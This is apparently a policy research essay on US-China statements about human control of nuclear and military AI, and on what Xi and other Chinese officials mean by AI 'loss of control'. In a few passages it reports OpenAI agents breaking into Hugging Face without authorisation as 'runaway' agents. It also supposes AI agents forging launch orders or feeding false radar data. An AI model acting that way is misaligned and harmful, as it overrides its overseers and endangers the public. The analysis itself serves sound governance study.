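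Each side used the Geneva talks to complain about the other. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but the Associated Press report in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* pointed out that their spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse. The Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), records a "stern stance" on American restrictions. It also says both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but it names none of the risks. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" and no material outcome. Sullivan concedes that the talks produced no significant results, although he credits them with identifying areas that needed more work. Judging by what each government published, the two sides discussed rival threats, namely China's use of AI and American efforts to restrict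 it.

Sullivan writes in the Mint essay that the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate because Chinese officials are "inherently skeptical" of American proposals to reduce risks. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan negotiated the deal and has an interest in describing it as difficult, but other evidence supports him. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported resistance before the agreement. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that included a call for human control over nuclear decisions.

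In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan how Beijing had changed its mind since its refusal in Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. One possible explanation is that the Lima statement was narrower. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul document also covered the actions that inform and carry out that decision, and so reached into warning systems and communications. China may also have found it easier to make a promise to the United States alone than to accept a document that other countries had drafted.

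### Delegation and loss of control

Delegation differs from loss of control because people choose to hand the decision to a machine. A government that connects its missiles to a warning system and lets the software launch them has delegated the decision to use them, even if it later regrets what the software does.

Delegation can cause a loss of control. If a launch system mistook sunlight on clouds for incoming missiles and fired, its owners would have chosen to let it decide but not chosen that launch, and they could not call the missiles back. Still, delegation and loss of control need different remedies. A leader can keep a promise not to delegate by giving an order. Preventing a loss of control also requires engineers who know how to build systems that stay within their instructions. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face even though the staff had not decided to let them.

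Sullivan's comments in Lima suggest that he was thinking about delegation. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he was not claiming that anyone was about to "hand over the control of nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence". He presented the agreement as part of nuclear risk reduction, which he defined as the practices countries use to avoid "mistake and miscalculation". The Mint essay mentions misaligned AI separately, as something one can imagine "looking further ahead". On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), an English-language report on the Chinese government's website, also treats the issue as a choice about who holds authority, describing the agreement as human control "instead of AI" over the decision.

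The sentence the two governments published does not mention artificial intelligence, although the sentences around it do. Read literally, it would rule out a simple automatic trigger as well as a sophisticated one. It could also cover some cases of loss of control. If an AI agent broke into a launch network and sent a forged order, humans would have lost control over the decision even though nobody had delegated it. A government that took the principle seriously would therefore also protect its launch systems against intruding software.

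The principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only some of the dangers of losing control of AI. An AI agent could feed false radar data to a president, who then orders a strike. This would satisfy the principle because a human made the decision, even though the AI started the nuclear war. The principle also does not apply to harm that does not involve nuclear weapons, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid.

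Humans could also give up the decision more slowly, in a way that falls between the two categories. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer with four minutes to decide and a single recommendation on the screen is formally in control, but the machine's recommendation more or less settles the decision, even though nobody chose to delegate it. The Lima sentence sets no minimum for what the human has to do.

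### What the sentence is evidence of

Of the four questions for judging a leader's words, the Lima statement does worst on the one about the AI race, because neither president denied that winning protects the winner. They spent part of the meeting arguing over American technology controls. Biden defended them, and Xi attacked the "small yard, high fences" policy, under which Washington tightly restricts a small set of advanced technologies. Sullivan told reporters that the administration would press its successor to continue the policy. In a later essay, he acknowledged that he worked to keep the American lead in AI while he sought this agreement.

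The statement mainly concerns people using AI, rather than AI acting on its own. It doesn't specify a harm, but it is reasonable to assume that both presidents thought a nuclear war started by a machine would be terrible for both countries. That shared threat existed long before capable AI systems, and governments can fear it without having any view about runaway AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the sentence on nuclear weapons was the only notable addition to a White House readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's, and it linked the American concern to Russian nuclear threats.

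Neither government gave up a weapon, a research programme or a secret. China did accept some awkwardness with Russia, which is probably the best evidence that its agreement was more than courtesy. It could have refused, as it had in Seoul. The awkwardness shows that Beijing wanted the agreement, but it could have had several reasons, including a fear of accidental war or a hope of starting well with the next American administration. The spokesperson's overview stresses that China was ready for dialogue with "the incoming US government".

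The statement is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear runaway AI, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that leaders with that fear would have accepted it with a probability of 0.7, and leaders who feared only a nuclear accident with a probability of 0.6. An observer who started at even odds that they feared runaway AI should then move to about 54 per cent. The statement is stronger evidence that the two governments can bargain over military AI at all. If governments capable of such bargaining would have reached this agreement within the year with a probability of 0.5, and governments incapable of it with a probability of 0.1, the same observer should move from even odds to about 83 per cent.

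Sullivan told reporters that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and that the statement laid a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. He was worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in these areas. The statement is a useful precedent because it comes from the two presidents, whereas the Geneva talks involved officials, and because either government could extend its principle of human command to other decisions without conceding that the other side was right about chips or Taiwan. A Chinese diplomat who wants to discuss AI and early warning can now start from words that Xi has already accepted, which matters because Chinese officials are careful not to go beyond the leader's positions.

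Sceptics reasonably reply that each side was promising to do what it already wanted to do. The Biden administration had committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand over the decision, and he admits in his essay that it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour of doing so. A leader who lets a machine launch his missiles also gives away the greatest power he has, and the Chinese Communist Party is unusually careful about who commands its armed forces. If neither leader was tempted to delegate, neither had to give up anything to make the promise or will have to in order to keep it.

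This reply is a little too strong, because either country could later be tempted to automate the decision to launch. A country that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation, so that a strike back would follow even if they were killed. That reason is stronger for China because it has fewer nuclear weapons. Liao says that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster and so act before its adversaries. Commanders who want speed will tend to see human approval as a delay. The promise may therefore constrain one of the countries in ten years, although it is not known to have changed any practice in either so far.

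Verification is a harder problem. The Lima statement has no provision for it, and Sullivan, like Rendall and colleagues, considers AI harder to count than missiles. Inspecting nuclear command would be especially difficult because it is among the most closely guarded secrets of both governments. Even an inspector beside the launch console could confirm only that a human was sitting there, not whether that human ever overruled the machine. Each president therefore has to take the other's word, and the worked game in the previous section showed how quickly restraint fails when a leader doubts it. With nuclear command, however, a leader who suspects cheating gains little by copying it. If China automated its launches, the United States would become less safe, but automating American launches would not obviously make it safer again.

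### What the two governments did next

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he said.

The nearest thing to a reaffirmation came two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would include a nuclear strike, so the new understanding covers the 2024 one by implication. It also extends to conventional war, as one would hope if the Lima statement had been a foundation for further agreement.

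In other ways the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement. Both governments included the Lima sentence in their published accounts, while the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The public knows of it from a television interview with one American minister, Bessent. The Lima statement called for human *control*, while Bessent spoke of a human being *involved*, and an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends would meet that standard. He also told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and, in the same remark, that AI should not be autonomous for "major" ones, so the scope is unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two governments' other AI agreement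 of 2026, to set up an incident channel, deals with accidents after they happen.

Bessent said the understanding would not soften the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In 2024, Sullivan similarly defended export controls and announced the nuclear agreement in the same press session. The two administrations agree on very little, but both have treated human command of weapons as something they can settle with China while intending to win the AI race. This is not encouraging for anyone hoping that a shared principle on weapons will grow into a shared fear of AI.

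The record on multilateral declarations is worse, and the American record has deteriorated. The main series of declarations comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI that month, which dozens of countries joined, but not China. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the summit document and China declined to. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

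These refusals do not show that either government wants machines to start wars. Great powers often dislike letting smaller ones write rules for their armed forces, and a government can refuse a text over one clause. China gave the clearest example in 2024, when it rejected the nuclear language in Seoul and accepted a narrower version from Biden two months later. The American change probably reflects the administration's attitude to international rules. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, and Bessent announced the understanding with Xi within days.

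In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI. All three accounts of the Lima meeting mention them, but both resolutions cover only civilian uses. On military AI, the two governments have preferred short statements of principle between their leaders, which each government can interpret for itself.

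## What Xi Jinping and other top Chinese leaders say about AI escaping control

Twenty months after he endorsed the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, considers this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to her contribution to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists hosted by Stanford University. The remark is the best evidence in Xi's own words that he fears AI escaping control, but its strength depends on what the Chinese terms mean, what he and his colleagues had said before, and what else was in the speech.

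### The Chinese terms

Chinese leaders have for years asked for AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), usually translated as "safe, reliable and controllable". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that in context the phrase was about national security and sovereign control over the technology, rather than the technical safety of the systems. An American who works on AI safety, though, will probably take the phrase as a promise to build systems that do what their developers intend.

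*Anquan* means both safety and security, and often only the context shows which. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle it. The word can cover many kinds of risk. In December 2024, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises. He listed deepfakes, cyberattacks and systems that nobody can explain as risks, but also China developing AI more slowly than other countries. If falling behind is a security risk, slowing down to be careful can make a country less *anquan*.

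The word *kekong*, "controllable", doesn't specify who has control. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chip made in China would be controllable in the last sense because no foreign government could cut off the supply, regardless of how an AI system running on the chip behaves.

*Shikong* (失控) combines the characters for "lose" and "control". People use it to describe a skidding car or an epidemic, so it suggests something that has stopped responding. The word doesn't easily describe dependence on foreign suppliers, so it is better evidence than *kekong* of a fear about the technology itself. It is still ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine has escaped or that another person has taken it over. In the Shanghai speech, the word has no subject or object to clarify which.

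These ambiguities let a translator influence the debate without making a mistake. Xi asked in Shanghai how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version translates the word as "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the newsletter Sinocism edited from a draft translation by the AI model Claude, translates it as "safety". An American reader may think of hackers when reading the first version and of a faulty algorithm when reading the second.

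### Human control as a principle

In May 2023, a Party meeting that Xi chaired called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and improve the security governance of internet data and AI, according to Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). In Party language, political security means above all the Party's hold on power. At that point, the leadership was mostly discussing control of AI in the older sense of protecting that power.

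Five months later Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that China wants other countries to adopt. One of them was to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan traces the idea to ethical norms that an expert committee of China's science ministry issued in 2021. Those norms were nonbinding and came from a single ministry, but the Initiative made this one a position of the top leadership. The Initiative also kept the older vocabulary, calling for AI to become more *anquan*, reliable and controllable.

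"Human control" is more informative than "controllable" because it specifies who should be in control. But like the Lima sentence, it doesn't distinguish between a machine that escapes and one that people put in charge. China also had a reason to promote the principle whether or not its leaders were worried about AI escaping control. Sheehan reports that Chinese officials have repeatedly feared exclusion from international AI governance bodies, and a country that proposes principles is harder to leave out.

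Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was not one of China's top leaders, but Chinese ambassadors rarely depart from official positions.

The next important text, from the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024, was for a domestic audience. The plenum, a gathering of top officials that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. Sheehan's more direct translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a job for a regulator.

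Sheehan looked at where the clause appears, because the wording alone doesn't show which dangers the Party meant. The clause is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological hazards, and immediately after a line on cybersecurity. The Party dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere in the text. He concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. In the commentary that followed, an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for making large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

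The plenum decision is better evidence than the Initiative of what the leadership worries about, because it was written to instruct Chinese officials, not to impress foreigners. But it gives little support to the idea that China shares a threat with the United States, because it groups AI with dangers a government can deal with on its own, such as contaminated drugs and factory explosions.

### Ding Xuexiang's grey rhino

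Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier and one of the Party's seven most senior leaders, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. He warned that if "reckless competition among countries" over AI continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", a term Chinese officials use for a very likely but neglected threat. He also said that China would not join such competition.

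Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, took the phrase "grey rhino" seriously. Top officials rarely apply it to a specific risk, and when they did so in finance, concrete government action tended to accompany it. But Ding was describing what happens when countries compete without rules, and he did not mention AI disobeying people. He also said a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, which presents safety as a way to develop AI faster.

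Ding's warning is still relevant because he attributed the danger to the race. His statement was harder to reconcile with wanting to win than most statements about safe AI. But he was speaking for the country that was behind, and Concordia AI itself points out that the speech was consistent with Chinese criticism of American export controls.

### The Politburo sessions

The Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, holds regular study sessions that outsiders know only through official summaries. At the session on 28 February 2025, the leaders treated AI as a public security issue, as the plenum had, and called for "preemptive prevention". A revised national emergency plan, released three days earlier, listed AI among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

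At the April 2025 session on AI, Xi called for emergency-response measures. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a Chinese standards body issued guidelines that September for responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and grade incidents into four levels of severity. They don't mention loss of control. Their reporting channels could later be used for a runaway system, but the body's officials evidently did not think Xi had asked them to prepare for one.

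Xi said little to foreigners about the danger that year. When he met Trump in South Korea in the autumn, he said the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but did not elaborate. The American side did not acknowledge that AI had come up.

According to Arcesati, Xi first warned about loss of control at the Politburo's January 2026 session, during a general discussion of future technologies. This is some evidence that he was sincere, because he was speaking to colleagues rather than courting developing countries or bargaining with Washington. However, the Party chose what to publish afterwards.

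### Li Qiang in June, Xi in July

A warning about loss of control that CBS News attributes to Xi and dates to June 2026 almost certainly came from Li Qiang, the premier and the Party's second-ranking leader. Li addressed the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, on 24 June. An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as warning of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", with "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep up. Arcesati would have had no reason to describe Xi's July speech as the first known instance if Xi had publicly given the same warning about AI in June.

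Li was talking about technology, and AFP added "such as artificial intelligence" in its paraphrase. The link is reasonable because he had just mentioned AI's effect on the speed of innovation. He also paired loss of control with "ethical lapses", a much broader worry. Li had stressed AI safety at Davos in 2024 and called for a global framework "as soon as possible" in July 2025, so the talk of losing control was the new element in Dalian. His audience of investors and executives also heard that China was a "safe haven" for business, and a promise of careful governance suited that message.

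On 8 July Xi told a large assembly of Chinese scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent. *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates the Party press, gives much of the text. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One phrase is thin evidence for that shift, but Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, also noticed that he gave AI safety more substance than usual in the speech.

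The rest of the speech, however, emphasized competition between countries. Ethics and security came last of its six points. Xi described scientific strength as increasingly the "core competitiveness of nations", called for major national projects in AI, and repeated the goal of making China a science and technology power by 2035. He also wanted China to have more influence over international rules. In the passage on AI's risks, he asked for technology that is *anquan* (safe or secure) and *kekong* (controllable), but did not use *shikong* (loss of control). He used that word nine days later in front of foreign leaders.

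Xi had apparently raised loss of control with his own colleagues at the January session, months before he spoke to China's scientists about AI as a double-edged sword rather than about loss of control. That weakens the sceptical argument that, if he were frightened of runaway AI, he would have told the scientists, the obvious people to tell.

### The Shanghai speech

Xi had never before attended the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, in person. Heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations were there, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), had four main points, on open innovation, on risk, on respect for different civilisations and on global governance. The Chinese and official English texts differ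 in some places that matter for what Xi believes:

| Chinese | Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | safe (or secure), reliable and controllable |
| 发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | gives equal weight to development and to safety (or security) |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | risks that arise within AI, and risks that derive from it |
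| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" | judge more precisely how far regulation should go |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | improve more promptly the measures against loss of control |

The second row matters most. Xi told the Chinese audience that development and *anquan* are equally important. The English version leaves this out, so he sounds more like a safety advocate in English than in Chinese.

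The line on loss of control comes in the closing remarks. In Chinese, Xi said that "the faster AI advances, the more we must" steer it towards the good of humanity, judge precisely how far regulation should go, and improve measures against loss of control. The second item is a warning against too much regulation as well as too little. Still, Xi linked the danger to the speed of progress, which fits a fear of the technology better than a fear of foreign suppliers or offensive chatbots.

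His wording was not a reaction to the runaway OpenAI agents, whose part in the Hugging Face attack became known only the following week.

In the second of his four points, Xi asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, build early warning and emergency response systems, prevent "abuses and malicious use", and keep AI "always under human control". Arcesati suggests that "inherent" could refer to flaws in the models' design, and that his wording could reflect more worry about unpredictable behaviour. Lu thinks the prominence of the phrase matters because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only as a formality.

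Two days later, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua whose title means "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability", explained the phrase. It gives technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of inherent and secondary risks. The specific problems it lists are biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data, which are very different from an AI system escaping. But it also mentions preventing AI technology from going out of control (*shikong*) and turning against human well-being. Xinhua's reporters seem to have had both dangers in mind without separating them, and Xi may have done the same.

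Immediately after his remarks about human control, Xi said that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The audience would have understood this as a complaint about American restrictions on chips and other technology. The Associated Press reported that he chided the US "for its curbs on tech sharing" (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026).

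The passage can support two opposite readings. Xi may have been arguing that if AI endangers everybody, a country that treats it purely as a matter of its own security makes the danger worse. Xinhua made a similar argument in its commentary, claiming that technical barriers only widen gaps and increase risks. Or Xi may have raised the risks to give a trade complaint some moral weight. The two readings are hard to distinguish in the Chinese text because *anquan* appears five times in the paragraph, first for keeping AI safe and then for the national security that Washington supposedly exaggerates. The second reading seems more likely for the sentence on national security, since Xi did not explain how export controls would make a system harder to control. He may still have been sincere about the risks in the sentences before it.

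Much of the remaining speech was a pitch to developing countries. Xi celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and offered 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Zhang Jun had compared AI to a wild horse, but in 2026 Xi called it a fine steed that China would make sure ran both fast and steadily.

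### Whether the speeches show a willingness to cooperate

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such statements. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Its evidence includes statements by Xi in Shanghai and Ding at Davos, Li's call for a framework, and the Initiative's support for an international institution to govern AI under the United Nations.

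The memo quotes carefully but treats context less carefully. Its quotation of Xi on loss of control omits the clause about making regulation precise, and its quotation on human control stops just before the complaint about national security. It presents Ding's grey rhino remark as a sign that China wants to coordinate on "the problem of AI", but Ding was talking about competition. The July version introduced Xi's words with the claim that he had warned that AI "could escape human control". Xi had not said that, and the October version omits the claim.

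MIRI is nevertheless right on its main point. Chinese leaders do keep asking for international rules, and in the autumn of 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised global governance of AI. But a government can want international rules for reasons unrelated to runaway AI, such as gaining influence in the bodies that write them. Chinese leaders also want the rules to come from the United Nations, where developing countries have a large majority, which is quite different from a bargain between Washington and Beijing to restrain their own laboratories.

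Contributors to the DigiChina forum are more cautious about what the leaders believe. Arcesati finds it unclear from the speech or other policy signals that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way the international AI safety community does. She points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, which seems to favour a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. Under that idea, a society that lets machines make all its decisions has lost control even if every machine follows its instructions.

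Lu is more optimistic and sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She says Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when those models lagged, and that Beijing has more reason to engage now that they are close to the best. She leaves open whether Beijing is worried about the risk or about its reputation, since a country that wants to sell its AI abroad and lead global governance has to show that it shares other people's fears. Leaders would give the same speeches in either case, but they would spend more on safety research if they were worried about the risk, and that spending is one of the things Arcesati suggests watching.

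Arcesati's doubt is about misalignment, though, and a leader can fear losing control of AI without having any view about misalignment. If Xi thinks that AI is moving too fast for anyone to be sure of stopping it, that fear could support cooperation even if he has never heard the technical explanation. His words in Shanghai are consistent with such a fear, but also with the general wish for order that he brings to most subjects.

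### The four questions

The table applies the four questions to the main statements.

| Statement | AI acting on its own? | Harm to both countries? | Winning is no protection? | A cost accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Unclear | Not stated | No | No |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | No | Implied | Partly | No |
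| Li in Dalian, June 2026 | Probably | Implied | No | No |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Probably | Implied | No | No |

In his speech, Xi was probably referring to AI itself escaping human control. He listed abuse and malicious use separately from keeping AI under human control, which suggests that he did not think misuse was the whole problem. He also used a word that usually describes the thing that escapes control. This is not certain because he gave no example of what might escape or how.

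No leader has said clearly whether losing control of AI in one country would endanger the other. Xi spoke of "common security" and of questions that the whole international community must answer, and Ding compared badly governed AI to Pandora's box. A listener can infer that everybody would suffer, but none of them said that an American system could harm China or that a Chinese system could harm the United States. In September 2026, China's minister of state security described a harm to the Communist Party's control, according to the Los Angeles Times.

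On the third question, Ding came closest to saying that winning the AI race would protect nobody, because he called the competition itself the danger, but he did not say that the winner would suffer too. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a symphony and not a solo performance. The previous week, however, he had told his own scientists that technological strength decides how countries compete, which fits poorly with a belief that winning the race protects nobody.

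A speech requires little of Xi, so it can't show much about what he would give up to keep AI under control. Leaders' words do have some force in China, though. Officials can now quote Xi when they use *shikong* ("loss of control") about AI, which makes it easier for a regulator to ask for money or powers.

The Shanghai speech is still stronger evidence of concern than a routine call for safe AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Chinese leader who feared losing control of AI had a 0.6 probability of using the word in a major public speech by mid-2026, and that one without the fear had a 0.3 probability of using it for reasons of reputation or diplomacy. An observer who started at even odds that the speaker had this fear should move to about 67 per cent. The second probability can't be very low, because the incentives Lu describes are strong, but it shouldn't be close to the first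 either, since Xi had spoken about AI for years without using the word.

That estimate covers only whether Xi fears runaway AI at all. The speech barely changes the odds that he sees it as a danger China and the United States share, and one that makes the race not worth winning, which is much harder to establish.

Beijing's actions on open models would be better evidence. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their best systems, so anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall a model after that, so a government that badly feared losing control would have reason to be nervous about the practice. Xi encouraged open source in the same Shanghai speech as his warning. Schaefer reads this as a decision not to abandon open source yet, despite the safety concerns, because foreign users who build on free Chinese models come to depend on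 them. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, but she can't tell whether the motive would be safety or stopping know-how from leaking abroad. If Beijing held back its most capable models from Chinese users as well as foreign ones, fear of losing control would explain the decision much better than worry about leaks.

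## How China's security ministry and regulators rank the risk

The officials who would have to act on Xi's warning about loss of control differ greatly in how much they emphasize it. On 1 September 2026 an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed "extreme loss of control" among five AI risks. Twelve days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks in the regulator's magazine and did not include AI escaping human control.

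Chen is by far the more senior of the two. His ministry runs China's counter-intelligence and much of its foreign espionage, so he was likely to write about enemies. His list is still the best guide to what the security apparatus considers urgent, and nearly every item on it is something hostile people might do with AI.

### Political control and human control

Political control is the Communist Party's command over information and society. A November 2026 commentary in *China Cyberspace*, the regulator's magazine, says the internet must be managed under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Party's top body, with government agencies, companies and ordinary users each doing their part. It calls the internet the "biggest variable", which the Party must turn into a source of growth.

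Human control of AI is a narrower matter, between a system and the people who run it. Either kind of control can fail without the other:

| Case | Do the operators control the AI? | Is the Party's political control at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy agency floods Chinese social media with faked videos | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese chatbot tells users something the censors forbid | Mostly | Yes |
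| An American AI agent escapes and damages only American companies | No | No |
| A system escapes and nobody anywhere can stop it | No | Yes |

A Party official can therefore be very worried about AI weakening political control without thinking about runaway systems at all. Of these two problems, Beijing and Washington share only runaway systems. If AI weakens the Party's control, the United States loses nothing, and Beijing may well suspect it of being responsible.

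### Chen Yixin's six dangers

Chen's article opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for great-power rivalry, according to the excerpt in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. He then summarises Xi's guidance on AI. In the translation in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the first point is that AI is a strategic industry, the second is that innovation is the driving force and security the baseline, and the third is the well-being of humanity.

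The dangers follow. The Chinese financial news site JRJ carried this part of the text:

| Danger | What Chen describes | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Faked video, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up antagonism | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| Cyberattack | AI that finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks | "Some countries and organisations" |
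| Espionage and leaks | Automated collection of secrets, and Chinese users who type sensitive data into foreign AI products | Foreign spy agencies, helped by careless users |
| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls and closed systems | "Relevant countries" |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, corrupted data, and laws that lag behind the technology | Nobody in particular |
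| Warfare | Algorithms that improve sensing, judgement and strikes | Rival armed forces |

None of these is a threat that China and the United States share. Five are threats from rivals. The remaining one, social governance, is a domestic problem that other countries also have, but an opaque algorithm in China does not harm the United States.

Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyber conflict has entered a new phase. He also warns that an outsider might remotely take over the permissions of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent nicknamed "Lobster" in China. He thinks AI went from a supporting role to a key one in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He concludes that whoever has the better algorithms will hold the initiative on the battlefield, which is a reason to race.

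Chen could point to recent events, although some involved Chinese mistakes. The New York Times report by Lily Kuo, which Infobae carried in Spanish, describes a hacking tool that a small team of researchers in California had revealed the week before. It could have taken over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Anthropic had also said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI was redirecting its users' queries to Claude, and that these included surveillance video linked to the Chinese military.

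Chen comes closest to describing AI acting on its own in his passage on cyberattacks, where he writes that attack and defence have become fully automatic and pit "AI against AI". But he says "some countries and organisations" use this capability to carry out complex hacking, so the AI still serves its owners' aims even when it runs without supervision. He also mentions automated decisions in the passage on social governance, but his worry there is that nobody knows whom to hold responsible.

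Chen's proposed remedies reflect the same priorities. *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, lists them in order. The first is the Party's overall leadership, including the principles that the Party manages the internet and data. Next come cooperation between departments and better monitoring, with a supervision platform for AI safety and regular guidance on risks. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in Singapore's Zaobao, adds that Chen wants more research on AI's basic principles, chips and software, and faster construction of data centres and shared data pools. The list ends with law, publicity and international cooperation.

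Chen proposes a monitoring platform to study the "potential risks" of new technology, which could also cover runaway AI systems. Most of the other remedies would make just as much sense if AI always obeyed people, and the research programme would speed up Chinese AI.

### Three newspapers on one article

American news outlets disagreed about what Chen had written. According to the Los Angeles Times, he warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control". Bloomberg, in *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026), reported that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. The New York Times contrasted his article with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

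The Chinese text describing the dangers supports the accounts in Bloomberg and The New York Times. Its sentence about political security describes hostile forces and people with ulterior motives misusing (*lanyong*, 滥用) generative AI to wage a war of opinion on China. In this sentence, the threat to the Party comes from these groups, who use AI as a tool. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave The New York Times an example of what Chinese officials fear, a faked video in which Xi appears to make an announcement he never made.

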